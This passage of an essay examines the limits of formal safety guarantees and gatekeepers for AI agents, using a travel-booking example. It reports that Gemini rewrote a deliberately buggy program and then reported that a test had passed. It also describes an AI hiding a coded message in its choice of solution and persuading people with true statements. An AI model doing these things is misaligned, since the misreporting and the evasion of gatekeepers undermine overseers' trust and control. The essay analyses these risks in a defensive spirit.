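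Hatfield-Dodds answered in a comment that it is "risible" to claim that anyone can build such models and get useful results from them. He has a point, because an accurate model can be useless. For an unfamiliar DNA sequence, the only accurate model available today might allow for almost any effect, and a gatekeeper using that model would refuse every new sequence. But the objection is weaker in some other areas. For example, "The provider will charge at most 1,000 EUR" is also a cautious statement, and it is precise enough to protect a budget.

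In another comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro offers a narrower version of the DNA proposal. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. Engineers might well be able to do this, but it is a much weaker guarantee than a proof that a design is safe for humans, because the safety of the sequences would depend on the board's judgement. Scientists would also need the board's approval for every new sequence.

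Better AI provers don't resolve this disagreement. Tegmark and Omohundro correctly expected rapid progress in automated theorem proving. But a prover starts from a model, and proof alone can't establish that a hotel charges a cleaning fee or that a molecule damages the liver. AI can also help people build models, but people still have to compare those models with evidence.

### Harm that nobody can define

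No formula covers everything people would call harm. The usual reply is that a gatekeeper doesn't need one. For example, the travel contract sets three specific rules instead of defining harm to the family, and the gatekeeper can enforce each rule separately.

This works for harms that people anticipated and that the state can record, but it works badly for a general requirement such as "Don't damage anything elsewhere." Suppose an agent's program sends ordinary queries to another company's database, and one combination of them triggers an unknown bug that deletes the data. To prove in advance whether the program is harmless, the agent would need a model of that database, including the bug. The gatekeeper could forbid all contact with other companies' computers, but then the program couldn't do much on the internet.

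Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers list specific threats and explain why each one would or wouldn't be a problem. Such a list can also support formal methods, since it is a good source of clauses for the specification and shows which threats no clause covers.

### Messages that obey every rule

A gatekeeper can control who receives a message, how many messages an agent sends and which files it attaches, but controlling a message's effect on the reader is much harder. An agent could send only true sentences to a permitted address and still persuade a family member to approve a larger budget. The tool model would describe the email correctly but leave out its effect on the reader's beliefs.

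One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. A cautious model would have to include the possibility that almost any message might persuade somebody of almost anything, so no useful message would pass the check.

Advocates of formal guarantees would avoid this problem by keeping people from talking directly with the most capable systems. In Omohundro's version, the AI receives a formal problem and returns only a solution and a proof that the solution is correct. A power company could get a generator schedule this way without anyone reading an argument written by the AI.

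This removes the easiest way to manipulate people, but not every way. If a million schedules satisfy the specification equally well, the AI's choice among them can carry about 20 bits of information, enough to send a short coded message to another system. The restriction also excludes much of what people want from AI. A chatbot, a tutor or a negotiator couldn't work under it at all. The same commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would remain, and Ammann's post gives no figure.

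### Attacks on the hardware

A proof about software usually assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stores in it. An attack called RowHammer breaks this assumption. By repeatedly accessing the same rows of a memory chip, a program can change bits in neighbouring rows that it has no permission to write. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, a January 2026 essay by two people who work on formal verification, describes RowHammer as an attack on our understanding of the chip.

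Engineers could include the chip in the proof, but the statement to be proved would be much longer, and people would have to review all of it. According to the essay, they can also assume nothing about the chip's behaviour, so that the proof holds whatever the chip does. That gives a stronger guarantee if it works, but most programs can't do anything reliably on a chip that might change any bit at any time.

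Omohundro answers such worries by stating which attackers the proof covers. He argues that proofs about software are enough if attackers can act only through the intended digital channels, but that physical attacks require a model of the device. RowHammer falls into both categories, because ordinary software causes the physical effect. A sensible precaution is to run the agent and the gatekeeper on separate computers, so that they don't share any memory chips.

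People who rely on a proof also need to know that it applies to the machine they are dealing with. In the 2026 *Safeguarded AI* thesis, Ammann lists this as an open problem for proofs that pass between organisations. Remote attestation can identify the software, but it can't rule out a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit.

### False confidence

A narrow proof can mislead people about what it doesn't cover. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* describes a similar problem with testing, in which an early version of Google's Gemini was asked to write a test for a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on the new version and reported that it had passed. The report was accurate, but it was about the wrong program. An AI could do the same with a proof by simplifying a program until the result is provable.

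Advocates can also encourage false confidence without saying anything false. In his comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the method is feasible, and about powerful AI in general when asked why it matters. He admits that the people giving these two answers are often different. Ammann says that the approach doesn't solve every AI risk and that she sees it as part of a larger portfolio. One researcher working on it agrees but adds that this makes "guaranteed safe" a misleading name.

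That criticism seems fair. A travel agency shouldn't advertise a "provably safe agent". It could truthfully make the narrower but still valuable promise that, under a published list of assumptions, the agent can't commit more than 2,000 EUR, send the passport to anyone but the consulate, or book a hotel without the required rating.

### Where the method fits

Both sides of the dispute largely agree that formal guarantees work best when somebody controls the resource, records can stay accurate, and people can define what counts as a violation.

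| Domain | What a gatekeeper can ensure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Total charges stay within a limit | Whether the purchases are worthwhile |
| Access to files | Only listed people can open a file | What those people do with it |
| Software | A program meets its specification before anyone installs it | Whether the specification describes what users need |
| Well-understood machines | A tank's water level stays within limits | Disturbances larger than the model allows |
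| Conversation | Messages go only to permitted recipients | Whether they deceive or manipulate anyone |
| Open-ended research | The agent stays within its budget and uses only permitted equipment | Whether its discoveries are true, useful or dangerous |

In the first four domains, the main requirement is about something people can measure or control. A payment provider can decline a charge, and an operating system can refuse to open a file. Programming languages have precise rules, though real compilers and chips may depart from them. Engineers know how fast a pump can fill a tank.

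Conversation has no such measure. The same true sentence can inform one reader and mislead another, depending on what each already believes. A contract can appoint an expert to judge messages, as the travel contract does for hotels, but a persuasive AI may be able to sway the expert too.

Open-ended research is difficult for a different reason, because nobody knows the possible results in advance. A rule against dangerous discoveries would need a definition of danger that covers things no one has thought of. The method does fit some research. For example, if a mathematician has already stated a theorem precisely, a checker can confirm an AI's proof of it, but it can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving.

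Many useful applications combine both kinds of requirement. One example is clinical trial design, which the 2026 thesis mentions as a possible area for AI with mathematical assurances. A proof could show that, under stated statistical assumptions, a planned trial has at most a 5% chance of declaring a useless drug effective, but it couldn't show that the drug has no unknown side effects.

### Assurance cases and named responsibility

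Even in a suitable domain, some assumptions are impossible to prove. Engineers can organise them in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system has a certain property, with evidence for each condition it relies on. The argument forms a tree. For the travel budget, the top claim is that charges never exceed 2,000 EUR. The next level contains the assumptions of the world-safety theorem, and the level below that contains more specific conditions on the ledger, the provider and the gatekeeper.

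Ciliberto and colleagues propose four ways to deal with each condition:

- Someone proves it. Engineers can prove that the payment tool writes to the ledger before it sends an instruction.
- A named party takes responsibility for it. The payment provider can promise to decline charges above the limit and supply evidence that its system does so.
- The parties reduce the risk. They can test the provider with small charges above the limit and compare its statements with the ledger.
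- The parties accept the risk. They may know that the contract doesn't cover everything they care about and sign it anyway.

A condition can have more than one label. For example, the provider may be responsible for the limit while the gatekeeper's operator monitors it. The tree also helps when something changes. If the provider introduces a 5% tolerance, engineers can follow the branches to find every contract that relied on the old limit.

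Naming a responsible party tells the family whom to ask for evidence and who should pay if a condition fails, but it doesn't make the condition true. The contract might, for example, automatically refund an excess charge from a reserve when the charge appears on a bank statement. That refund is itself a tool, so it needs its own model and checks. Otherwise, someone could empty the reserve with a forged statement.

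### Monitoring the model

The gatekeeper's operator can also compare the model with what happens. If booking fees are at most 5% in the model and a statement shows a fee of 6%, the model is wrong. The gatekeeper should then stop admitting bookings and leave the fallback control in charge until somebody corrects the model. Ammann recommends this kind of *runtime monitoring*, which switches to a trusted backup when observations don't fit the model. She also suggests adjusting how far ahead each guarantee reaches, since a model may be reliable for the next minute but not for the next month.

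Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. This objection is too strong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring tests whether it is. But he is correct that a system that needs monitoring isn't safe beyond doubt.

Monitoring also has limits. It detects the 6% fee after the hotel has charged it, so the family may already be over budget. Its main benefit is preventing the same error in the next ten bookings. Some errors never appear in the data. If a consulate employee secretly copies the passport, every record will still look normal.

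### Reviewing specifications

As AI takes over the search for proofs, people's work moves to the statements to be proved. The 2026 thesis says that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to understand and audit. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* starts from a more sceptical position but reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the best way forward is to develop better methods for finding out what people want and for checking that a specification expresses it, along with more secure proof checkers.

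This review could become a bottleneck. A group of AI agents can produce specifications much faster than people can read them, and a reviewer who approves hundreds a day will miss things. ARIA is therefore funding tools that direct reviewers to the decisions that matter most and show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The aim is for a small team to supervise a much larger group of agents. The thesis presents this as a goal, not a result, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

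Reviewers also need the authority to make the choices in a specification. An engineer can calculate that a power grid's control system has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a blackout each year, but that doesn't settle whether the people the grid serves should accept the risk. The thesis calls for ways for affected groups to deliberate about such limits, including when they disagree.

In the travel example, if an outside company runs the agent's language model, that company receives every email the agent reads, even though each tool call carries a valid proof. The gatekeeper does not block this because the contract restricts only who gets the passport. Before signing the contract, the family has to decide whether the company may see the rest of what the agent reads.
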